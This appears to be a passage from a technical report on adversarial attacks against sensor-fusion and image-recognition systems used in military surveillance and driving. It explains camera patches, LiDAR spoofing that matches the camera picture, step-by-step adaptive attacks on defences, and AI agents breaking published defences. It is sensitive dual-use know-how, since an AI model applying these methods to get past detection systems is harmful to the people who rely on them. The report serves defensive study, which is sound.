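Suppose three sensors make no errors of their own, and an attack suppresses each of them half the time, independently. If one detection is enough for a report, the attacker has to suppress all three, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The last column of the table assumes that an attempt takes the same resources for each sensor, and that the attacker chooses the combination of sensors that takes the fewest resources to attack.

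| Detections needed (k) | Sensors to suppress | Sensors to fake | Chance of hiding if the attacker targets all three | Lowest cost per success, compared with a single sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 12 times |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 times |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.875 | the same |

With k = 1, the attacker mounts three attacks per attempt and needs eight attempts per success, for a total of 24 attacks. A single sensor takes one attack per attempt and two attempts, for a total of two. This gives the factor of 12, well above the factor of about 5 for the best adversarially trained classifier. With k = 3, deceiving one sensor is enough, so the two extra sensors do not raise the cost of hiding.

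These factors shrink quickly when the assumptions don't hold. In the RAND scenario, perhaps only one kind of sensor captures the asset, in which case a two-of-three vote misses it even without an attack. A launcher's crew can also defeat the radio receiver at no cost by staying silent. The attacker then has only the camera and the radar to deal with, and the factor drops from 12 to 4 for k = 1 and from 3 to 1 for k = 2. A majority vote would then protect no better than a single sensor.

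The sensors may also fail together. If whatever hides the target affects all three at once half the time, the target has a 0.5 chance of staying hidden under every rule. With k = 1, a false alarm from any one sensor also becomes a false alarm for the whole system.

### The Uber crash and the case for a tracker

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle had LiDAR, radar and a camera. Zhang and colleagues use the crash, as investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, to show that several sensors can fail at once. The camera did not detect the pedestrian until two seconds before the impact, and by their reading two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. They infer that an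 object unusual enough to confuse one model may well confuse another.

The software also erased its record of the pedestrian's past positions each time it changed her label, which it did at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the collision. It assumed that any object labelled "other" was standing still. When it identified her correctly, it had too little history to predict that she would cross the vehicle's path. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, and the investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision.

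Nobody attacked the car, and Zhang and colleagues themselves think its software relied on individual sensors as their detections arrived, rather than fusing the data. The crash is therefore stronger evidence for keeping an object's history than against majority voting.

Their preferred remedy is software that maintains an internal model of the objects around it, much like a multi-hypothesis tracker. When a sensor detects something, the software tries to match it to a known object, regardless of that object's current label. If the match is uncertain, a multi-hypothesis tracker keeps several explanations, for instance that two detections came from one truck or from two, and gives each a probability. As later data change these probabilities, the tracker drops explanations that become very unlikely.

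Suppose a radar detects something at the same spot on three successive passes, while the camera and radio receiver detect nothing. A two-of-three vote rejects the target every time. A tracker could instead compare three hypotheses. On each pass, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of a radar detection and the chance of a camera miss under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. For simplicity, the calculation ignores the radio receiver, and the starting values are invented.

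| Hypothesis | Start (%) | Chance that radar detects (%) | Chance that camera misses (%) | After pass 1 (%) | After pass 2 (%) | After pass 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No launcher | 99 | 5 | 95 | 91 | 45 | 5 |
| Launcher, not disguised | 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Launcher disguised from the camera | 0.5 | 80 | 90 | 7 | 52 | 94 |

One hypothesis allows for a disguised launcher, so the camera's failure to find anything is only weak evidence against one. The repeated radar detections are then enough to conclude that a launcher is present.

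The calculation treats the three passes as independent, which is optimistic, because a metal shed or a corner reflector left in a field by the enemy would return the same strong echo each time. The tracker needs a hypothesis for each of these, and every plausible hypothesis added makes the answer less certain. Engineers also have to anticipate the enemy's disguise or decoy, or at least include a general hypothesis that a sensor is wrong.

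### Why one camera can mislead a fused model

In a vote, a deceived sensor can change only its own detection. Feature-level fusion sets no such limit. In its simplest form, the fused score is a weighted sum of a camera score c and a radar score r:

score = 0.7 × c + 0.3 × r

Suppose the system reports a vehicle when the fused score is above zero. If the camera and radar both give 4, the fused score is 4. If a patch pushes the camera score down to −3, the fused score is 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × 4 = −0.9, and the system no longer reports the vehicle, although the radar data have not changed. Equal weights would not solve the problem, because an attacker who could push the camera score down to −6 would still bring the fused score to −1.

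Ordinary training sets the weights to minimize errors on ordinary data, without measuring the risk that an enemy will alter an input. A camera image may therefore receive a large weight because it is rich in detail, even though it is the easiest input for an enemy to alter.

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, tested six camera–LiDAR models on nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from vehicles with several cameras and a LiDAR. Models that use only LiDAR locate objects better than models that use only cameras, but the researchers attacked only the camera data, using patches they computed with full access to each model.

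In one test, researchers inserted a patch one metre square into the camera images, covering about a ninth of a car's rear. The average detection score for the car fell from 0.73 to 0.16, and all six models scored below the reporting threshold of 0.30. A camera-only model's score fell from 0.96 to 0.10. The undisturbed LiDAR data gave the fused models very little protection.

In another test, the patch lay on the road seven metres ahead of the victim's car and was meant to hide everything nearby. This worked against only two of the six models, whose mAP fell from 82 to 35 and from 89 to 55. Both analyse camera images with a transformer, a type of network that relates distant parts of an image to one another. Most of the other models use convolutional networks, which work mainly on small neighbourhoods of pixels. When Cheng and colleagues rebuilt one of the two vulnerable models with a convolutional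 network, the sensitive areas shrank towards the objects. The two kinds of model had performed about equally well on clean data, so using a convolutional network may protect against patches placed beside a target without much loss of accuracy, though it does not protect a vehicle with a patch on it.

The attack needed little computing time: about 12 hours on one graphics processor to find a model's sensitive areas, and about three more for each patch. Attacks on LiDAR have needed lasers or industrial 3D printers. An attacker who can choose the sensor will choose the camera, so adding LiDAR to a feature-level fusion system may make it little harder to attack.

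The attack's range was short, though. In a simulator, a patch half a metre square cut a car's score to 0.19 at 8 metres but only to 0.63 at 15 metres. A patch one metre square still worked at 15 metres. For a physical test, Cheng and colleagues photographed three people near a printed road patch and replaced the camera images in 30 existing recordings with these photographs. The people's average score fell from 0.67 to 0.22. But the LiDAR data came from the original recordings, in which other people had stood in similar places, so no LiDAR scanned the patch.

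None of the six models uses decision-level fusion. If a separate LiDAR model had produced its own detections, and a single detection had been enough to register the car, a patch that affects only cameras could not have hidden it. The experiment is a strong warning about learned fusion, but it does not refute the RAND proposal, which combines finished detections.

### When the radar adds too little

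The same weakness appears when radar replaces LiDAR. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) attacked five camera–radar models on nuScenes, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances. They applied eight disturbances to the camera image, all blurring or lens distortion, and three to the radar data, disturbing only one sensor at a time. The table shows how far the detectors' mAP fell, as a percentage of its clean value, under the strongest setting of each disturbance.

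| Disturbance | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: vertical motion blur | 25 | 25 |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200 per cent | 4 | 8 |
| Radar: 70 per cent of points removed | 3 | 3 |
| Radar: false points added, half as many as the real ones | 2 | 7 |

The difference was even larger for distance estimates. The mildest motion blur raised their average error by 37 to 251 per cent, depending on the model, while the worst radar errors raised it by 13 to 21 per cent.

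Zhou and colleagues attribute the small effect of the radar attacks to the way such detectors commonly work. The software first finds candidate objects in the camera image, then keeps only the radar points that match one of them. This filter removes many false radar points. But if the camera misses a vehicle completely, the software has no candidate to match with the vehicle's radar echo, so it misses the vehicle too, as it would under a rule that requires every sensor to agree. The small effect of losing 70 per cent of the radar points is therefore not very reassuring, because it reflects how little these models use radar.

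These disturbances were crude, more like a dirty or shaking lens than a computed pattern, so a better attack on either sensor could do more damage. The experimenters also altered only the front camera's images. The vehicles carry other cameras, which may be one reason the loss levelled off at about 25 per cent.

### False echoes that match the picture

An attacker can also attack only the LiDAR. A device detects the LiDAR's pulses and sends back laser pulses timed so that the sensor records points where there is nothing. Hallyburton and colleagues first repeated an older version of this attack, which places a false car in the scene regardless of what the camera records. Three of the four fusion models they tested generally accepted the false car less than 5 per cent of the time, even with no special defence. The fourth was more vulnerable, but almost 40 per cent of its detections were false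 even without an attack.

This is the best experimental support for the idea behind the RAND proposal. If false data from one sensor contradict data from the other, fusion can filter them out. Hallyburton and colleagues then designed an attack that avoids the contradiction. A single camera gives an object's direction but not its distance, so a real car in the picture is compatible with LiDAR points anywhere along the line of sight. The attacker adds false points some metres in front of or behind the real car. The fusion software matches these points to the car in the image and reports a car in the wrong place.

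In one example, 20 randomly scattered false points outweighed 238 real ones, and the model placed the car at the false position. The team simulated more than 75 million attacks on seven models, four of which used fusion. For cars 15 to 40 metres away, an attacker could create a false object in nearly every scene. At 35 metres, the attacker could hide about half of the real cars from six of the seven models. These figures count a scene as vulnerable if any tested number and placement of points succeeded. A real attacker would not know in advance which combination would work, so a single attempt would succeed less often.

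The attacker needs to know the approximate position of a real vehicle but nothing about the model. This attack requires little more than the older one, which suggests that fusion made attacks harder mainly for attackers who ignored the camera. However, the laser and the victim were both stationary in the physical demonstration, and the team had not yet shown that a laser could track a moving victim.

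Tracking objects over time did not solve the problem either. Hallyburton and colleagues used a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next position from its past motion and corrects the prediction with each new detection. A gate rejected detections that were too far from the predicted position. The attackers shifted the false points a little at a time to imitate a moving car. Eight of ten false detections passed the gate within two seconds, and the filter predicted a collision about a second later. In another case, five false detections made a car ahead appear to accelerate away, although its real speed had not changed.

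A Kalman filter of this kind keeps one estimate of each object's path. A tracker that keeps several hypotheses could also allow for the possibility that the new points are false. The experiment did not include such a tracker, so it is unknown whether this would have been enough.

A defender benefits from viewing the scene from above. With a map of the terrain, an aerial camera's software can convert most positions in the image into positions on the ground. If a vehicle 3 metres high is seen from 45 degrees above the horizontal, the line of sight past its roof meets flat ground only 3 metres behind it, so a false radar echo 20 metres away would not match the image. At 2 degrees, the line meets the ground 86 metres behind the vehicle, which gives the attacker far more room to place a false echo. Steep views from a second direction would help the defender most.

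### One object against two sensors

Attacks that deceive two kinds of sensor at once had begun to appear by June 2021. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) computed the shape of an object so that its image and its laser echoes would both mislead a self-driving system. They 3D-printed the object and recorded it with real sensors. They report that the attack worked from different positions and carried over from one fusion method to another.

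Such an object removes much of the benefit of requiring several detections. Under a two-of-three rule, the attacker has to defeat two sensors, and can do so by making and placing one object. The object is harder to develop than an ordinary patch. Hallyburton and colleagues point out that the attacker needs the deployed models or very similar ones, and must compute how the shape affects both sensors. Cao and colleagues were also free to choose their object's shape. An army cannot reshape a missile launcher, although it could attach panels or covers to one.

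Patches that affect both visible and infrared cameras are closer to military practice, since drones often carry both. Visible cameras measure colour and infrared cameras measure heat, so the attacker can design one layer for each. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (December 2023) describes a printed poster with a cold patch fixed to its back, designed with a search that does not require access to the models. The combined patch deceived both kinds of detector in physical trials. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) pursued the same goal some months earlier, and criticised previous infrared attacks based on light bulbs or special clothing as hard to carry out.

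Designing the layers separately makes the attack easier to develop, because the attacker can work on two patterns one after the other instead of searching for a single pattern that works against both sensors. Both layers still have to work at the same moment, so if each works half the time, independently, the pair works a quarter of the time. A cold patch might need to be much larger against a hot engine viewed from a drone, or might fail altogether.

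Few researchers have looked for attacks on several sensors at once. Khan and colleagues found that only a few of their 48 studies examined fusion. They mention work by Zhu and colleagues on objects that interfere with LiDAR, camera and radar together. In a purely digital simulation, they also coordinated an infrared laser with false LiDAR echoes to create objects that are not there. The shortage of known attacks on three sensors may therefore reflect a lack of research as much as the difficulty of the task.

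### Checking the sensors against each other

A fusion system can test whether its sensors agree before it combines them. For a camera that estimates an object's distance as d₁ and a radar that measures it as d₂, Zhou and colleagues suggest dividing the difference by the combined uncertainty:

e = |d₁ − d₂| / (σ₁ + σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the uncertainties of the two estimates. The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If the camera gives 60 metres with an uncertainty of 3, and the radar gives 40 with an uncertainty of 1, then e = 20 / 4 = 5, which is a serious conflict.

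The number can't be used to work out which sensor is wrong. Zhou and colleagues propose predicting the current scene from earlier ones. If the object was at about 41 metres a moment ago, the camera is more likely to be wrong. The system can then give the camera less weight, or switch to radar alone when the camera becomes useless. This is a design for future work, which they have not tested. An uncertainty estimate alone would not be enough, because a model can be very confident in a wrong answer. The prediction can also be wrong if the attacker has already shifted the track slowly, as Hallyburton and colleagues did.

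Existing checks did badly against false echoes that match the camera picture. Hallyburton and colleagues found that CARLO, which rejects a detected object when too many laser pulses seem to pass through it, missed more than 99 per cent of the successful attacks on the four fusion models. Shadow-Catcher, which looks for a plausible shadow behind each object, missed 58 to 91 per cent and wrongly rejected 64 to 97 per cent of real objects. The team did not run a third method, LIFE, which compares the LiDAR data directly with camera images, but argued that it would fail because it compares them in the flat camera image, where the false points fit.

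Attackers can also use a check to hide real objects. When the attackers added false points behind a real car, CARLO deleted the car's detection because laser pulses appeared to be passing through the car. The attack worked more than 40 per cent of the time at 50 metres. A safer design would keep the detection until an analyst had reviewed the conflict.

Sensors often disagree when there is no attack, which limits how far analysts can investigate conflicts between them. Suppose that a camera and a radar each miss 20 per cent of vehicles without any attack, for unrelated reasons. They will disagree about 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of vehicles. An alarm for every disagreement would send about a third of ordinary traffic to the analysts, before counting false detections. The system therefore needs to account for whether a sensor should have detected the object. It is normal for a camera to miss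 a truck under trees, but a miss on an open road in good light deserves attention.

### Training for the loss of one sensor

Engineers can also design and train the fusion layers to withstand a deceived sensor. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2022) confirmed that standard models fail when an attacker computes the most damaging change to any single input. It then combined a new fusion design with training against such attacks, so that the model uses the agreement among its inputs to resist the altered one.

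The tests covered detecting objects on roads, recognising actions in kitchen videos and judging sentiment in recorded speech, each with three kinds of input. The paper reports better resistance to attacks on a single input, with no loss of performance when no input is attacked. That would be a clear advantage over ordinary adversarial training, which usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The method works with feature-level and later fusion, so a defender could add it to many existing designs.

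Three inputs matter here because two that agree can expose a third that does not. With only a camera and a radar, the model has no majority to rely on. However, an attacker who can deceive two of the three inputs consistently, as the printed objects and layered patches described above could, may make the model treat the correct input as the faulty one.

### Fusion with a guarantee

*MMCert* (2024) presents what it describes as the first certified defence for models with several kinds of input. The defence makes many copies of the data, each keeping only a small random sample from every sensor. The model gives an answer for each copy, and the defence uses the most common one. If the attacker can alter only a limited number of pixels and radar points, many of the copies will contain no altered data.

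A simplified example shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose that each copy keeps 10 of 10,000 camera pixels and 5 of 1,000 radar points, and that the attacker can alter 200 pixels and 10 points. The chance that a copy contains no altered data is about

0.98¹⁰ × 0.99⁵ = 0.78

The attack can therefore change at most 22 per cent of the votes. If the correct answer wins by 75 per cent to 25 on clean data, the worst case is 53 to 47, and the correct answer still wins. If each copy keeps 50 pixels instead of 10, the chance that a copy contains no altered data falls to 35 per cent, and the guarantee no longer holds.

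Smaller samples therefore give a stronger guarantee but leave the model with less information. This is a serious limitation for surveillance, since a distant truck may cover only a few dozen pixels and most sampled copies would contain almost none of it. *MMCert* was tested on finding the road surface in driving scenes and on recognising emotions, where the relevant information takes up much more of the input. It did significantly better on these tasks than randomised ablation, an older certified method for a single kind of input that was extended to several for the comparison.

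Decision-level voting offers a simpler guarantee. If three separate models process three sensors and one detection is enough for a report, no attack on two of the sensors can hide a target that the third detects. This holds regardless of the size of the painted pattern or how well the attacker knows the models, but it depends on the third sensor working and being out of the attacker's reach. The same rule also lets an attacker create a decoy by causing a false detection on just one sensor.

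## Testing layered defences and updating them in the field

A system that follows the advice of Zhang and colleagues has several layers of defence. As with ensembles and multiple sensors, an extra layer helps little if the attacks that defeat one layer also defeat the others. Experiments since 2017 suggest that software layers working on the same image often share this weakness.

### Combining weak defences

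*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations of defences against an attacker who knew the model and every layer. It measured how much an image had to be altered to defeat each system. This measure, distortion, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. On a small CIFAR-10 image, a distortion of 0.6 is equivalent to changing every colour value by about 3 of its 255 steps.

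The first combination, feature squeezing, joins two transformations. Bit-depth reduction is meant to remove small changes to many pixels. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, is meant to remove large changes to a few. The software runs the classifier on the original image and on both transformed versions, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. The attack succeeded on every image, with these average distortions:

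| Defence | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Median filter | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Both, with the alarm | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On the digits, an attacker needed 23 per cent more distortion to beat the combination than to beat bit-depth reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 the attacker needed less, which is odd because an image that avoids the alarm must nearly always mislead the classifier after bit-depth reduction too, so the combination should be at least as hard to beat. The attack on bit-depth reduction alone was probably not the best possible, so all these figures are upper limits on the distortion an attacker needs.

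The second combination used 21 classifiers for handwritten digits, one trained on all ten digits and 20 on subsets of them. Making all the relevant classifiers output the same wrong digit took 81 per cent more distortion than causing an error in a single classifier. Part of the increase may come from the attacker aiming for a wrong digit chosen at random, which is a harder goal. When the target was a digit that models often confuse with the real one, the increase was only about 35 per cent.

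For the third combination, He and colleagues used three attack detectors from separate research groups and treated an input as an attack if any of them flagged it. Evading all three raised the distortion from 0.11 to 0.18. The next table shows how often an alteration computed to evade one detector also evaded the others.

| Computed to evade | Evades the separate network (%) | Evades the network on inner layers (%) | Evades the density estimate (%) |
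|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network trained on attacked images | 100 | 43 | 96 |
| A network that examines the classifier's inner layers | 51 | 100 | 92 |
| A statistical estimate of how typical the features are | 21 | 18 | 100 |

An attacker who knows only about the detector that examines inner layers can compute alterations to evade it. The separate network catches 49 per cent of these alterations and the density estimate catches 8 per cent, so at least 43 per cent pass all three detectors. The attacker therefore needs at most 2.3 times as many attempts per success as with the known detector alone. An attacker who knows about all three can compute alterations to evade them all at once.

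The amount of distortion an attack needs is a poor guide to how difficult the attack is. Distortion matters to an attacker who must keep an alteration invisible, but paint on a truck doesn't have to be invisible, although more distortion may mean painting a larger or higher-contrast pattern. The experiments also used tiny images in which the attacker could change every pixel, and every layer received the same image, so they give little evidence about layers that use different sensors.

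*ATHENA* (2020) is more hopeful about weak defences. Its developers found it hard to choose two or three transformations that worked against every attack, so they proposed using many. They train a separate classifier on images changed by each transformation and combine the classifiers' votes. They argue that a large and varied group can cover its members' weaknesses. Similar ideas have a discouraging record, though. The mixture of random transformations that Sitawarin and colleagues tuned gave almost no protection against their strongest attack.

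### Thirteen defences that had passed their own tests

By 2020, developers had largely accepted that they should test a defence with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, put the share of defences tested this way at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time they wrote. They examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. Most added no robustness, since accuracy under attack fell to that of a baseline model. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

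One of the thirteen was a method by Pang and colleagues (2019) for making the members of an ensemble more diverse. Zhang and colleagues appear to cite this work when they call ensembles a powerful countermeasure.

The attacks needed no new techniques. Developers had often reused an attack that had defeated some earlier defence, without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues describe a different procedure:

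1. Read the paper and the source code, and form a hypothesis about why the defence might fail.
2. Attack the complete defence, including any preprocessing, as directly as possible.
3. If the defence has many parts, find the one or two on which it depends and concentrate on those.
4. Choose a loss that always rises as the attack gets stronger. With a poor choice, even a perfect search can end in an alteration that fails.
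5. Try several search methods, including some that need no gradient, and give them enough steps.
6. Use what each failure reveals to improve the attack, and repeat.

In step 4, the tester can try to get past software that looks for signs of attack by picking an ordinary image of another class and altering the input until the network's internal features match that image's. The features then look natural, so the software has little to detect.

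With this procedure, Tramèr and colleagues also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, although their developers had claimed that the combination worked better than either did alone. As with thermometer encoding, a layer that weakens the attack used in training keeps the model from learning to resist strong attacks.

Athalye and colleagues recommend that testers count an image as lost if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If one attack succeeds on half the images and another succeeds on the other half, reporting them separately gives 50 per cent accuracy for each, but an attacker who can try both would reduce accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues also compare the final adaptive attack to a test on data that a model has never seen. If developers change the defence after the test, they need a new attack designed for the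 new version.

Defences still do worse in adaptive tests, where the attacker knows about the defence, than in ordinary ones. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple preprocessing on pictures of web shops that AI agents use. Against an attacker who did not know about the defence, JPEG compression kept accuracy at 40.0 per cent and adding noise kept it at 39.6 per cent. Against one who did, accuracy fell to 8.3 and 12.1 per cent respectively. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that developers of defences for language models mostly test them with old prompts or weak automated attacks.

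### When a second layer adds cost

The earlier example of a painted pattern shows why it matters whether the layers fail together. The pattern lasts for 1,000 uses, at a cost of 500 dollars each. Suppose, with invented figures, that either layer alone would halve the attacker's success rate.

| Situation | Development cost ($) | Success rate | Cost per success ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layers | 200,000 | 0.8 | 875 |
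| One layer | 200,000 | 0.4 | 1,750 |
| Two layers that fail independently | 200,000 | 0.2 | 3,500 |
| Two layers that the same attacks get past | 200,000 | 0.4 | 1,750 |
| Two layers, after the attacker designs a new pattern against both | 400,000 | 0.7 | 1,286 |

In the last row, two layers protect less well than one layer whose existence the attacker has not discovered. The experiments suggest several conditions for getting closer to 3,500 dollars:

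- Each layer must still work against an attacker who knows about it. A transformation that an adaptive attack reduces to nothing will not help in combination either.
- Defeating one layer should not help to defeat the next. This is most likely when the layers measure different physical properties, as a camera and a radar with separate models do.
- The layers must not interfere with each other. Purification, for example, made an adversarially trained classifier less accurate under attack.
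- The attacker should have no chance to rehearse. Someone with a copy of the system can test a pattern against all its layers in a workshop. Without a copy, the attacker learns only from trials in the field, which may reveal the pattern to the defender.

### GARD and its test platform

The US military has paid for work on both the defences and the tests. In 2019 its research agency, DARPA, announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme. DARPA (2019) said that existing defences protected only against specific attacks chosen in advance, and that it wanted defences that work more broadly. On the programme's web page, *GARD*, DARPA also describes common measures of robustness as simplistic and possibly irrelevant to security, and promises tests based on realistic scenarios.

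The main result for testers is Armory, a software platform on which researchers run a defence against known attacks in a set scenario. They can then change the scenario and repeat the test under otherwise identical conditions. DARPA (2021) released it to the public together with three other resources:

- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a library of attacks and defences, from which Armory takes many of its attacks. It covers altered inputs as well as tampering with training data and theft of models.
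- APRICOT is a collection of images for testing object detectors against physical adversarial patches.
- A self-study course from Google contains deliberately broken defences. Each represents a common idea, and researchers practise by finding out why it fails.

Repeatable tests are useful because, as DARPA noted, developers often believe a defence covers many attacks, then discover that a minor variation defeats it. But a platform that runs known attacks can't replace the procedure of Tramèr and colleagues, who found that no single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences. The self-study course comes closer to filling that gap because it trains people to design attacks. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, compared the open release to cryptography, where methods improve because outsiders can try to break them.

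Published work with DARPA funding includes SAC, the patch-removal method that did well against its developers' own adaptive attack but much worse in the outside test by Wang and colleagues.

DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reported that DARPA had passed GARD's defensive tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The transfer makes it easier for military programmes to use the tools, but does not show that they stop attacks in the field.

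### SABER and tests on real vehicles

Most of the experiments described so far used stored images or took place in a controlled outdoor setting. DARPA acknowledges in its description of a newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of battlefield AI therefore remain "largely unknown".

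SABER is meant to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* reported that the targets are autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that the military could field within one to three years. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, the programme should run for about two years in four stages, with three-quarters of the time spent building the team and its tools and carrying out assessments.

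Two features of the plan concern how hard the systems are to attack. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) explains that the red team will receive different amounts of information about the system under test, to show how much access matters. Zhang and colleagues also studied how much secrecy matters, but on tiny photographs. The red team must also consider effects on multiple sensors. DARPA said this in reply to a bidder who asked whether deceiving one would be enough, given that the ground vehicle carries cameras and LiDAR and the drone carries visible and thermal cameras.

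The programme also combines different kinds of attack. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told DARPA that researchers know many ways to degrade an AI system but have not fully explored how an enemy could combine them. An enemy might break into a network to learn which model a drone carries, then paint a pattern designed to fool that model. A test that covers only the pattern would assume that the model stays secret.

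The red team's success rate in such tests would be only one of the quantities needed to estimate the cost of an attack. If the team also recorded its working hours, failed trials and materials, analysts could estimate the development cost and the cost per use, which they now have to guess.

### AI systems that break published defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If that were still true, attackers would need some expert labour to break each new defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), two of whom had worked on the 2020 paper, tested the claim in *AutoAdvExBench* by having language models try to break published image defences without human help.

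They started from more than 600,000 research papers and narrowed them down to 46 with defences they could still run, which gave 51 implementations. For comparison, they added 24 defences with short, clean code from the self-study course that GARD distributes. The language model works as an agent: it writes programs, runs them and revises them based on the results. It receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must return altered images in which the change to each pixel stays within a set limit. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

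The agent worked through four stages. The figures are for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best single model in the first version of the study.

| Stage | Defences completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence on an image and obtain its output | 31 |
| Make it possible to compute a gradient | 22 |
| Carry out a working single-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working multi-step attack | 11 |

Most failures occurred before the attack itself, while the agents were trying to work with other people's code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version did not contain. When a defence masked its gradient so that following it did not produce a useful attack, the agents never found the right workaround. Finding such workarounds had been the main achievement of Athalye and colleagues.

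In the final version of the study, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30 per cent of the research defences, compared with 13 per cent for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Several agents together broke 37 per cent of the research defences and 87 per cent of the course exercises. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results probably understate what current systems can do.

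In the first version, each attack attempt cost between $0.51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with OpenAI's o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts, so each defence it broke cost about $4.

Some of the agent's attacks may have succeeded partly because it remembered published ones, since researchers had already published attacks on several of these defences. However, giving the agent the published attack did not noticeably help. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a successful attack does not prove a method ineffective, because they may have run some defences with poor settings.

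Other studies have automated more of the attacker's research. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents developed attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 published methods. Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026) used agents to tune and blend three known attacks on images, and reported that the resulting attacks transferred better between models of different design. Their system, ARMOR, is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' detector-training method of the same name.

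The saving for a military attacker is limited because the benchmark gave the agents the defence's code and a working copy of the model. They also did not have to photograph vehicles from the air, print a pattern or test it outdoors. Suppose that expert work on the defence accounts for 50,000 dollars of the 200,000-dollar development cost in the painted-pattern example, and that an AI system does this work for almost nothing. If the pattern lasts for 1,000 uses, the cost per success falls only from 875 to 813 dollars. If it lasts for 20 uses, the cost falls from 13,125 to 10,000 dollars.

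Automation helps the attacker most when the defender updates often, because the attacker has to repeat the work for each new version. It can also help the defender, who has legitimate access to the code and can use agents to attack each update before release. *Claudini* recommends this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any defence.

### Detecting an attack, retraining and redeploying

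Zhang and colleagues expect some attacks to succeed whatever the defence, so they also consider how quickly the defender can recover. Their model is the electronic warfare of the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radar and radio. The lesson they draw is that speed matters in three tasks: recognising that the enemy has defeated a system, withdrawing it and issuing a replacement. They estimate the times for an AI system as follows:

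| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Detect that something is deceiving the AI | Highly variable |
| Develop a software patch, another countermeasure or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Install the new software | Hours |
| Train personnel in new procedures | Weeks |

The estimates are judgements, but their order is plausible. Retraining against a specific attack is often easy once the defender has examples of it, as it was with the corner reflectors.

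Detection is the uncertain step because a successful hiding attack produces no report. Zhang and colleagues write that the time depends on luck, on how often people make spot checks and on statistical alerts. A simple calculation shows how much the spot checks matter. Let c be the share of images rated empty by the software that a person nevertheless examines, u the number of times a day that the attack hides a vehicle, and T the number of days needed to retrain and redeploy. If each use produces one image, and the person always recognises both the vehicle and the attack, the average number of successful uses before the defence catches up is

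1/c + u × T

The first term does not contain u. An enemy who uses the pattern more often is discovered sooner, but after the same number of uses. With ten uses a day and 11 days for retraining and installation, the results are:

| Images checked | Uses before discovery | Uses during retraining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 110 | 1,110 |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 110 | 210 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 110 | 120 |

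When checks are rare, faster retraining makes little difference. When one image in a hundred is checked, the rate of checking and the speed of retraining matter about equally, and with more frequent checks the defender gains more by retraining faster. More checks also take more labour. If the software rates 100,000 images a day as empty and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, checking one in a hundred takes about eight hours of work a day, and checking one in ten takes about 83 hours.

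In practice, discovering an attack may take longer. Detectors routinely miss ordinary vehicles, so an analyst who finds one missed truck has no strong reason to suspect an attack. Bright paint would be a clue, but a pattern that resembles normal camouflage may not stand out until the detector has missed several vehicles.

Statistical alerts work only against large-scale attacks. If the software normally finds 200 trucks a day on a road, and trucks pass at random, the count will vary by about 14 from day to day. An alert could therefore catch an enemy hiding a hundred trucks but not ten. The enemy's failures may be more useful. When a pattern painted on a truck does not work, the software reports the truck as usual, and the analyst who reviews the report can see the paint.

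### Striped trucks in Ukraine

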